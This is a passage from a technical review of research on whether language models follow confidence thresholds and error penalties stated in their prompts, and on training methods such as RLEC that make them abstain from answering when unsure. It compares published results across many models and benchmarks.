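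A separate threshold for each topic would need its own labelled questions. If 499 questions are divided evenly among ten topics, each has about 50, and a 5% limit allows only one wrong answer per topic. In their work on claim filtering, Cherian and colleagues developed methods that adapt the guarantee to the question's topic. No method can provide a guarantee for every individual person, because nobody has a calibration set of people exactly like that person.

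The count of wrong answers also depends on how accurately the answers are graded. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues graded 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand and compared the results with those of several automatic graders. A standard measure of word overlap misgraded 45 answers, and a simpler one misgraded 13. Gemini Pro, asked to compare each answer with the correct one, misgraded 4, even with a cut-off tuned on the same 100 answers.

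They used this last grader and calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. For the 3.5% in the table, the true rate could therefore be as high as 8.5%, above the 5% limit. On TriviaQA's short answers, the simpler word-overlap measure made no mistakes in 100 checks, so the true and measured rates could differ by only about one point.

More recent graders are better but still make mistakes. Moon compared two graders with hand-checked labels on 240 random replies, each labelled right, wrong or an abstention. A language model grader agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a fixed text-matching rule agreed on 83.8%. A 3% grading error rate may be tolerable when the limit on wrong answers is 20%, but when the limit is 1%, the grader may make more mistakes than the system it is grading, so someone has to check the 299 answers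 by hand.

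## Whether models follow a threshold stated in the prompt

Moon calls a model compliant with a threshold t stated in the prompt if it answers exactly when the probability it assigns to being correct exceeds t. Compliance doesn't require those probabilities to be accurate. A model that assigns a probability of 99% to every answer complies with t = 0.9 by answering every question, however many of its answers are wrong.

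### Two checks on the decisions alone

Nobody can observe this probability directly, but compliance still limits how a model's decisions can change. Suppose the model has a probability p for each question, and p doesn't depend on the threshold in the prompt. At threshold t, a compliant model answers the questions with p above t. Any question with p above a higher threshold also has p above t, so the questions answered at the higher threshold must all be among those answered at t. Two checks follow:

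- Coverage must not rise as t rises.
- A model that declines a question at one threshold must not answer it at a higher one.

The second check is stricter. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions at t = 0.5 and 50 at t = 0.9 passes the first check, but it fails the second if 15 of those 50 are questions it declined at t = 0.5.

A model that always answers or always abstains passes both checks while ignoring the threshold, so passing doesn't prove compliance. Failing is strong evidence against compliance but not proof, because random sampling can flip a close decision and a stricter threshold in the prompt might change the model's probabilities.

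Researchers also compare a model's score with the 0 points it would get by always abstaining. A negative score can come from probabilities that are too high or from a failure to apply the threshold to them, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. A positive score doesn't prove that the model followed the threshold either. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, scored 0.33 points per question when Moon stated t = 0.75, yet its abstention rate fell from 40% to 37% as t rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

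### Large models respond to the threshold, but loosely

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal in the 2026 version of their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. Their prompt tells the model to abstain when its confidence is below t and uses the credit version of the scoring. Four frontier models passed the first check by abstaining more as t rose. Moon gives their scores on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, converted to points per question under the penalty version.

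| Model | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models would have scored higher by never answering. At t = 0.9 an error loses nine points, so a score of −1.01 means that Claude Opus 4.5 got at least 11% of all questions wrong, and more if it got any right. A model that followed the threshold and had accurate probabilities would get at most 10% wrong, even if it answered every question. The models became more cautious, but not nearly enough to follow the stated threshold.

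Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the response more finely by varying the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt told the model to judge its confidence silently, then give the number of its answer if its confidence was above the threshold, or "5" if it was below. A "5" stood for a request to consult another model that knew all the answers.

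GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that it already abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most likely option always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model following the threshold should have answered every question. The offer of expert help may have made abstaining look more attractive than an ordinary "I don't know" would.

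Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to GPT-4o's decisions, using its answer probabilities after temperature scaling as the measure of confidence. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. For a compliant model, the two would be equal. By this formula, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46% when its confidence was 80%. When its confidence was below about 54%, it was more likely to abstain whatever the threshold, even at 0%.

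Abstention also increased gradually as the threshold rose. A model that followed the threshold exactly would always give an answer it was 80% confident in when the threshold was below 80%, and never when it was above. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o withholds such an answer about 18% of the time at a threshold of 0% and 85% of the time at 100%.

The multiplier on confidence was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions in an earlier test without a stated threshold. These choices make the models look more responsive than an operator should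 expect from an untested prompt, though they make sense for studying how abstention works once it happens.

### Larger penalties change little

A prompt can state the error penalty λ instead of the threshold, so that the model has to calculate the threshold itself (a penalty of 10 implies t = 0.91). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with penalties of up to 100. The questions came from three sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. The prompt gave the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and requested an answer with a confidence level.

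Abstention rates and the models' stated confidence both stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. To separate bad decisions from bad confidence estimates, Wang and colleagues checked each decision against the model's stated confidence. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 68% when the penalty was 10 or more. At that confidence it should have abstained on almost everything, but its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of the questions.

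Adding an instruction for the model to use its confidence in deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. However, the prompts with and without this instruction both told the model to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues found something similar in their study of Reinforced Hesitation, where varying the stated penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed the behavior of 11 models.

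A reward for abstaining has more effect than a penalty for errors. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told GPT-5 mini that it would earn points for abstaining as well as for right answers, and then multiplied each figure by 100 in turn. If a right answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, then the threshold is

t = (γ + β)/(α + β)

The table compares this threshold with what GPT-5 mini did on PopQA questions. The coverage figures are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Zong and colleagues report.

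| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | above 1 | 43% |

A hundredfold increase in the penalty did not change coverage, although the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.99. A hundredfold increase in the reward for abstaining lowered coverage by 26 points. In the last row, abstaining scores 40 times as much as a right answer, so a compliant model would never answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions.

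Other sentences in the prompt had as large an effect as the payoffs. The full I-CALM prompt uses the payoffs in the first row, asks for a confidence score and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Coverage with this prompt was 56%. Removing the principles raised coverage to 68%, and removing the request for confidence lowered it to 25%, although the implied threshold was 0.70 in all three cases.

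### One line outweighs the threshold

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from that of the surrounding words. The main tests used the 12 versions of four small open models described earlier and the wording from the *Nature* paper. On 500 short factual questions, Moon tested four conditions (no threshold rule, or t = 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9), each with and without the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rates.

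| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models on average failed the first check.

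The extra line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. Moon couldn't fully separate these effects, but results with other wordings suggest that naming the option matters more. An instruction to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention at t = 0.75 to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised abstention to 55%. Three rewordings of the rule itself gave abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%, although all stated or implied t = 0.75.

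The flat rates in the bottom row of the table could come from a model that ignores the threshold, or from one that follows it but has less than 50% confidence in almost every answer. If abstention is already 93% at t = 0.5, it has little room to rise. If the released version of OLMo 3 7B was following the threshold, its confidence must have been below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. This is possible, since it answered only 32% of those 483 correctly when told never to abstain.

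Two other results are harder to reconcile with compliance. With the line in the prompt, four larger or different open models abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions. They had room to abstain more, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. Without the line, the small models also failed the second check. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, they declined an average of 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. For the released OLMo 3 7B, the figure was 40%.

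Some of those reversals are probably noise. In a separate test, Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions from the released OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, and the decision was the same in all five replies for only 45 questions. A small change to the prompt could easily flip decisions this close. But noise alone wouldn't make the average abstention rate fall as the threshold rose.

A model can also seem cautious because it abstains often, yet choose very poorly which questions to answer. On 200 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, the released OLMo 3 7B abstained on 88% at t = 0.75 and answered the other 24 incorrectly.

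### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable probability to compare with it. Moon tested this by supplying a probability in the prompt. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probability ranged from 20% to 95%.

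If the prompt says that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a compliant model would give it at a threshold of t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. Moon measured how much the model's probability of giving the answer fell between those thresholds when the stated chance was 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%. Moon then subtracted the fall at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the right decision is the same at both thresholds. A model that follows the threshold exactly scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

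The 12 small models averaged 0.037, and the highest score among them was 0.093. A model whose decisions change gradually could score only 0.22 on this measure even if its switching point, the stated probability at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, is in the right place. Moon therefore also estimated the switching points. For the released OLMo 3 7B, the switching point was 55% at t = 0.5, 64% at t = 0.75 and 68% at t = 0.9, so it rose only 13 points when the threshold rose 40.

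The same small models did better when the prompt left out the question and answer and only described a quiz with a candidate answer. Their average score rose to 0.182, and the three versions of Tulu 3 8B scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the prompt showed a real answer. Some of the models can therefore compare two percentages, at least roughly, but they do so much less when there is an actual answer to give. This may be partly because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimate of the answer about as much weight as the stated one.

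Larger models did better on the probe but did not follow the stated threshold more closely. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. When these two models had to decide whether to abstain from their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

### Why the studies disagree

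Model size explains part of the disagreement. The models that clearly abstained more as t rose were GPT-4o, the large open models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, and the four frontier models in *Nature*. Moon tested much smaller models, and also found that in three model families the larger model responded more in the probe. But size can't explain all of it, because Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, which is about as large as the DeepSeek model that did respond to thresholds.

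The prompts differed at least as much. Kumaran and colleagues spelled out the procedure (estimate, compare, then print one digit) and listed abstention as a fifth choice in every prompt. Wang and colleagues stated only the points, so their models had to derive the threshold before applying it. The studies also used different ranges of thresholds, and a model's response to the threshold that is visible between 0% and 100% may be hard to see between 50% and 90%.

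Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward. This would explain an apparent conflict between Moon's results and those of Zong and colleagues, who found that rewarding abstention had a strong effect. In the *Nature* wording, t is the reward for abstaining, so raising it should have had a strong effect too. However, Zong and colleagues' largest effect came from a reward 40 times that for a right answer, which is a much cruder signal than a change in t from 0.5 to 0.9.

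How researchers count abstentions also affects the results, because a reply can fail to answer a question without saying so. In Moon's tests without the extra line, a language model grader counted about 20% of the replies as abstentions, but only 12.7% of the replies declared an abstention in the first sentence. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was undeclared. Counting only declared abstentions cut the share of questions with reversals to at most 2.3% for those models, but the share for OLMo 3 was between 32% and 54%. The main findings about t held under both ways of counting. The single-digit replies in Kumaran and colleagues' study largely avoid this problem.

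### What keeps a model from complying

Poor probability estimates account for many of the low scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence after the fact. This improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more, but none scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

But poor estimates can't explain why a model acts against the confidence it has just stated, as GPT-5 nano did, or why it hardly uses a probability given in the prompt. Evidence also suggests that models have usable internal estimates that affect their decisions. When Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, abstention ranged from 7% to 66.5%. (They built the alteration from the gap between the model's confidence in an answer and its confidence in abstaining, so it may partly have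 changed the preference for abstaining directly.) In Moon's tests, when software applied t to the recalibrated P(True) scores of the 12 small models, coverage fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 4% at t = 0.9, but the models' own decisions showed no comparable change.

More specifically, the models fail to connect their confidence estimates to the threshold stated in the prompt. This is clearest in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which could apply a threshold to a probability they were given but hardly applied it to their own answers. The smaller models are also weak at comparing a given probability with the threshold.

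Habits left by training could cause this. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the incentives to guess described earlier. It would also explain why a named option has so much influence, since models are trained extensively to follow instructions about the form of a reply but probably very little to act on a numerical threshold. Under the same rule at t = 0.75, the three versions of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, while the versions of the other three small models abstained on 3% to 12%. This suggests that how often a model abstains depends heavily on its training. However, none of these studies changed the training to test the idea, and the models also differ in what they know.

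Moon tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the detailed results on wording and the probe may not carry over to frontier models. The newest model in any of these studies is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from March 2026, and later models may behave differently. An operator can test whether a model follows a stated threshold, and doesn't need labelled questions to do it. The test is to run the same few hundred questions at several thresholds, look for reversals, and then repeat the run with a prompt that permits "I don't know" but states no number. If coverage is about the same with and without the number, the threshold isn't controlling the model's decisions.

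## Training one model to follow any threshold

If prompting alone does not make a model follow a threshold, a developer can try training it to do so. This threshold-conditioned model would use a policy learned in training to decide whether to answer, as a fixed-policy model does, but its decision would change with a number t in the prompt. An operator would not need a confidence score or software to compare that score with t, and an end user could set t by typing it.

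### Refusal tokens

An early method trained the model to decide whether to answer but kept the adjustable number outside the prompt. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin each response with a special token for either declining or answering. Before writing anything else, the model computes a probability for the declining token. If that probability is above a cut-off T, software inserts the token, and the model usually goes on to decline. Raising T makes the model answer more often, which is the opposite of the effect of raising t.

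Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low cut-off, the model corrects the author to H. G. Wells, but with a high one it gives the date 1952.

The training data included about 10,000 requests that the model should decline, including harmful requests and questions it could not answer. Another version had five declining tokens, one for each category of request, so an operator could reduce abstentions without weakening the model's refusal of harmful requests.

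However, the declining token's probability reflects how much a request resembles the ones the model learned to decline, not the chance that an answer would be wrong, so setting T to 0.25 does not give a threshold of t = 0.75. Jain and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and measured how often the model declined at each. The method also requires access to token probabilities, so in practice it works like a confidence score with an external threshold.

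### Two attempts with the number in the prompt

Before they turned to stated confidence, Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a model to follow a threshold given in the prompt. In their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, each training question came with a random threshold t between 0 and 1. The prompt gave the threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t) points, and the reward used the same penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024.

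The model's abstention and error rates barely changed with t. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often solved fewer problems than a model trained on correctness alone. At t = 1, where it should always abstain, it still gave some wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues attributed this to a "noisy optimization landscape", in which the random thresholds made the reward too erratic for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

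Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success when they trained a single adjustable version of their MATH model. Each prompt stated a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points between a penalty of 0 and a penalty of 10. Across the five models they had trained separately, one for each penalty, the rate varied by 34 points.

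They also trained a model with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five. It scored slightly higher than the adjustable one. Their explanation starts from the fact that the score is linear in the penalty. If a model ignores the number in the prompt, its average score is

share right − 3.6 × share wrong

This is the same score the model would get if the penalty in every prompt were 3.6. The model can therefore improve a lot during training without using the number in the prompt, and Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that it learns this simpler solution first.

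The scores given earlier for their separate models show that the adjustable model would gain only about three points per 100 problems by learning to read the penalty. Across the five penalties, using the matching model for each gives an average of 68.2 points, while using the λ = 2 model for all of them gives 65.4.

He and colleagues cite the paper by Mohamadi and colleagues for another explanation, that a single model has too little capacity to perform optimally at every penalty. The current version of that paper emphasizes the training process more and calls the single adjustable model "an open optimization problem". The difference matters because a developer can fix a training process without a larger model.

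### How training can erase the penalty

He and colleagues trace the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to the rescaling step in GRPO, the training algorithm that TruthRL also uses. For each question, GRPO samples and scores a group of responses. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

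Suppose a group has six right answers and two wrong ones. Each right answer earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1 point at t = 0.5 or 9 points at t = 0.9.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Group average | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong answer minus the average | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.73 |

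The penalty is nine times as large at t = 0.9, but the division cancels the difference. In any group with only right and wrong answers, a wrong answer's advantage is −√(right ÷ wrong), which depends on the number of each and not on the penalty. The penalty also cancels out when a group has only abstentions and wrong answers. If all the responses have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

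A group with all three outcomes preserves some of the difference between thresholds. With four right answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers, an abstention has an advantage of −0.30 at t = 0.5 and +0.42 at t = 0.9. Training would then discourage abstaining at the lower threshold and encourage it at the higher one, which is correct for a model that gets two thirds of its answers right. But He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

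To fix this, they subtract the average but skip the division, so a wrong answer in the first example has an advantage of −1.5 at t = 0.5 and −7.5 at t = 0.9. They call the full method RLEC. When they put the division back, the abstention rates for different thresholds became nearly identical again. Doubling the group size to 16 responses, which should produce more groups with all three outcomes, did not fix Explicit Risk Thresholding.

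This diagnosis does not explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, because their training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, already leaves out the division. One possible reason is that they trained for only 150 steps. RLEC's training data and batch size imply about 590 steps, and its abstention rate at t = 0.9 separated from its rates at other thresholds only around the middle of training. The prompts also differed. RLEC's prompt stated the required confidence, while theirs gave only the points, so the model had to work out the threshold. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

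### Scaling the reward

Without the division, a few errors at strict thresholds can outweigh everything the model learns at lenient ones and make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply every reward by

(1 − t)^b

where b is a number they can vary. This scaling leaves the best policy at each threshold unchanged. The table shows its effect on the group with six right and two wrong answers.

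| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a right answer, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Score of a wrong answer, t = 0.9 | −9 | −2.85 | −0.9 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, t = 0.9 | −7.5 | −2.37 | −0.75 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, t = 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.06 | −0.75 |

At b = 1, groups without abstentions have the same advantages at both thresholds, as they did with the division. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so their scores are always one point apart. The advantages still depend on t in groups that include abstentions, but a model trained with b = 1 throughout hardly learned to distinguish the thresholds. A model trained with b = 0 throughout distinguished them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

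RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The model learns to use the threshold from the large early differences, and the smaller later ones keep training stable.

The schedule seems to matter less than leaving out the division. On the test questions, models with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 scored as well as the scheduled model or slightly better. The scheduled model was more accurate when it had to answer every question, averaging 46.6% over eight benchmarks compared with 45.7% and 45.8% for the fixed models, but most of that gap came from AIME. A one-point difference could also be chance, because He and colleagues trained each version only once.

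### What RLEC achieved

The main RLEC experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and 30,000 training questions. Half were mathematics problems, and half came from the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs that Damani and colleagues used. One question in ten had a threshold of t = 0, and the rest had a random threshold up to 0.9, rounded to two decimals. The model was prompted to answer only if its confidence was at least t, and otherwise to write "I am not sure."

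Across the eight benchmarks, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Three other models hardly changed with t: one trained on correctness alone, one with TruthRL's fixed penalty and one with Explicit Risk Thresholding.

Per 100 questions, these figures amount to about 55 right and 26 wrong answers at t = 0.1, and 41 right and 10 wrong at t = 0.9. The stricter threshold avoided about 16 errors but lost about 14 right answers. Its 81% accuracy on answered questions was also below the 90% that the prompt required. A user whose error penalty was λ = 9 would have lost about 46 points per 100 questions, and would have been better off if the model had answered none of them.

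The model also responded to small changes in t. He and colleagues tested thresholds 0.01 apart on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 1,024 attempts for each. Abstention rose steadily with t, and selective accuracy generally met or exceeded the threshold. At low thresholds, raising t removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. The pattern continued up to t = 0.95, slightly beyond the range used in training.

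He and colleagues describe this as, to their knowledge, the first successful training of a single model to follow explicit confidence targets. The description is fair in that the model responded clearly to t, but the model didn't always reach the requested accuracy. Their results are also averages over many questions, so they show that coverage falls as t rises but not how often decisions on individual questions reversed.

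### Missed targets on factual questions

A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, came closer to its targets overall but not on every kind of question. The table gives its results on five of the eight benchmarks. The shortfall is how far selective accuracy fell below t, or zero if the model met the threshold. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Both measures are averages over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

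| Benchmark | Accuracy with no abstentions | Average shortfall (points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8% | 0.0 | 0.504 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 0.0 | 0.091 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1% | 7.2 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 20.0% | 20.9 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 8.3% | 36.8 | −0.132 |

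On the two factual benchmarks, the model scored below the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining. Low accuracy alone can't explain this, because the model also got most of the AIME problems wrong and still met its targets there.

The 36.8-point shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified implies that only about 9% of the model's answers were right on average across the thresholds above 0, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer everything. The model abstained on many of these questions, but it was almost no better than chance at choosing which ones to answer.

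He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which gives the model less opportunity to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. The training data may also have contributed, because mathematics problems and questions about supplied paragraphs give a model little practice at judging what it remembers. Letting the model write up to 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000 raised its score to 0.003 on AA-Omniscience and to −0.084 on SimpleQA-Verified.

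The average shortfall can't show by itself whether a model adapts to t. Among the 4B models, the one trained with b = 1 throughout had an average shortfall of 10.9 points over the eight benchmarks, compared with 11.4 for the scheduled version, although it barely distinguished the thresholds. A model can meet a range of targets by being cautious at all of them. (The comparison between RLEC and RLCR, which trains stated confidence, comes later.)

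### Training on worked examples

Moon tried to teach the released OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds by fine-tuning it on example responses to 2,276 trivia questions instead of using rewards. When the prompt stated t = 0.5 or 0.9, the example response contained an answer only if the model's recalibrated P(True) score was above t. When the prompt stated no threshold or told the model never to abstain, the example response always contained an answer. Moon then tested the model at thresholds it had not seen in training.

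| Threshold in the prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training examples | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Coverage | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at t = 0.3 than at t = 0.5, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. It had learned roughly the right behaviour at the two thresholds in its training examples, but not a rule that connected them. It learned little about which questions to answer from the examples at t = 0.9, because only 3.3% of them contained an answer.

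The abstentions also depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to 93–94%. When Moon stated the rule in points instead, with penalties that implied thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, the model answered 32–42% of the time and did not answer fewer questions as the penalty grew.

A second version was trained on examples at four thresholds, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Reversals occurred on 0.1% of the questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. It scored higher than always abstaining at t = 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training examples, and about zero at t = 0.75.

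The four-threshold version still failed a test that Moon had set in advance. The test required its decisions at each new threshold to match the P(True) rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring training threshold, and they never did. Asking for a short reply again raised coverage to 93%. Moon trained this version only once and on 50% more examples, so the improvement may come partly from the extra training.

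The first method worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At t = 0.75, which was not in its training examples, the model scored 0.088 points per question under the penalty version of the scoring, up from −0.054 before training. This result also came from a single run, on 500 questions.

RLEC's training used about 90 thresholds, which may be why it avoided the gaps that Moon found between two thresholds. But He and colleagues trained and tested RLEC with the same prompt wording, so their results can't show whether a request for a short reply would also undo its abstentions. An operator considering such a model should use the product's own system message when running the coverage test described earlier.

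## Fixed policies and adjustable thresholds compared

In theory, a threshold on a good enough confidence score does at least as well as any fixed policy, for every user. Suppose a model has drafted an answer to each question, and each answer has a probability q of being right, given everything the system could know about it. Any policy, fixed or adjustable, picks a set of answers to show, and its expected score is the sum of what each of those answers adds on average. By Chow's rule, an answer adds points on average only when q is above λ/(1 + λ), so no set has a higher expected score than the set of all answers above that threshold. If the confidence score equals q, software can pick exactly this set for any λ.

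Franc and colleagues prove a matching result for coverage. For example, a policy that answers half the questions has the lowest selective error rate when it answers the half with the lowest risk of error. They also show that the best answers don't depend on the coverage target. The most probable answer is best for both cautious and bold users, so in theory a developer has no reason to train different answers for them.

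The argument has three premises:

- The threshold and the fixed policy choose among the same answers.
- The score ranks those answers as well as the available information allows.
- The score is calibrated, or the operator has labelled questions to find the right cut-off.

If a fixed policy reliably beats a threshold at the same penalty, at least one of these must be false.

A calibrated score can still rank answers poorly. In the 100-question example, 30 answers had 80% confidence. Suppose 15 of them had a 95% chance of being right and the other 15 had a 65% chance. The score is still calibrated, because 80% of the 30 are right on average. At λ = 9, a threshold on the score shows only the 20 answers with 95% confidence and earns 10 points. A fixed policy that had learned to recognise the 15 better answers would show those too, for a total of 35 answers and 17.5 points.

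### Five fixed models against one score

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two arrangements on MATH. They trained an RLCR-style model, which states a confidence with each answer, and withheld answers with confidence below λ/(1 + λ). They compared this model at each penalty λ with the model they had trained for that penalty. The table gives results per 100 problems.

| Penalty λ | Cut-off | RLCR right | RLCR wrong | Fixed model right | Fixed model wrong | Fixed model's lead in points |
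|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 88.5 | 11.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 18.6 |

Fixed policies and adjustable thresholds perform about equally when errors carry no penalty, and fixed policies do better as the penalty grows. Part of their lead comes from RLCR's poor calibration. Raising its cut-off from 0.83 to 0.91 removed 38.2 right answers and 3.2 wrong ones, so about 92% of the answers in that range were right. That is just above the 91% needed at λ = 10, so the software should have shown those answers. A cut-off of 0.83 would have raised RLCR's score from 16.7 to 22.9 and reduced the fixed model's lead to about 12 points.

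The same correction would have cut the lead at λ = 2 from 4.4 points to 1.2. It would have shown the answers with confidence between 0.50 and 0.67, which were right 80% of the time. An operator with labelled problems could have found both corrections without retraining.

The score was also coarse. Cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.83 gave almost identical results, so the model hardly ever stated a confidence between them.

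Recalibration can't remove the rest of the fixed model's lead at λ = 10, because RLCR's confidence score ranked its most confident answers poorly. Answers scored above 0.91 were right 94% of the time, hardly better than the 92% for those just below. If the operator showed all of the higher group and a random half of the lower one, RLCR would match the fixed model's coverage of about 66%, but it would give about 4.2 wrong answers per 100 problems, compared with 2.8 for the fixed model.

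Training with a high penalty seems to have produced that difference by teaching the model which problems to answer, with little effect on how well it answered them. The published figures imply that the λ = 0 model got about 95.5% right when the 878 problems on which the λ = 10 model mostly abstained are excluded. The λ = 10 model was right on 95.8% of the problems it answered. A score that ranked the answers better could in principle also be used to select which problems to answer.

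Mohamadi and colleagues agree that the two methods would make identical decisions if their answers were the same and the confidence was perfectly calibrated. They attribute the gap to RLCR having a harder task to learn. Their comparison also somewhat favours the fixed models, because they kept the version of each one that scored best at its own penalty but used a single version of the RLCR model for all five penalties.

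### A threshold in the prompt against a threshold on stated confidence

RLEC, the model trained to follow a threshold in its prompt, is also adjustable, so comparing it with RLCR tests two places to put the threshold. He and colleagues trained models of two sizes with each method. The results below pool all the questions in their eight benchmarks and average over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is again how far selective accuracy fell below t.

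| | RLEC, 4B | RLCR, 4B | RLEC, 30B | RLCR, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no abstentions | 57.4% | 57.4% | 64.1% | 64.2% |
| Average shortfall (points) | 1.3 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Average score | 0.214 | 0.235 | 0.261 | 0.236 |

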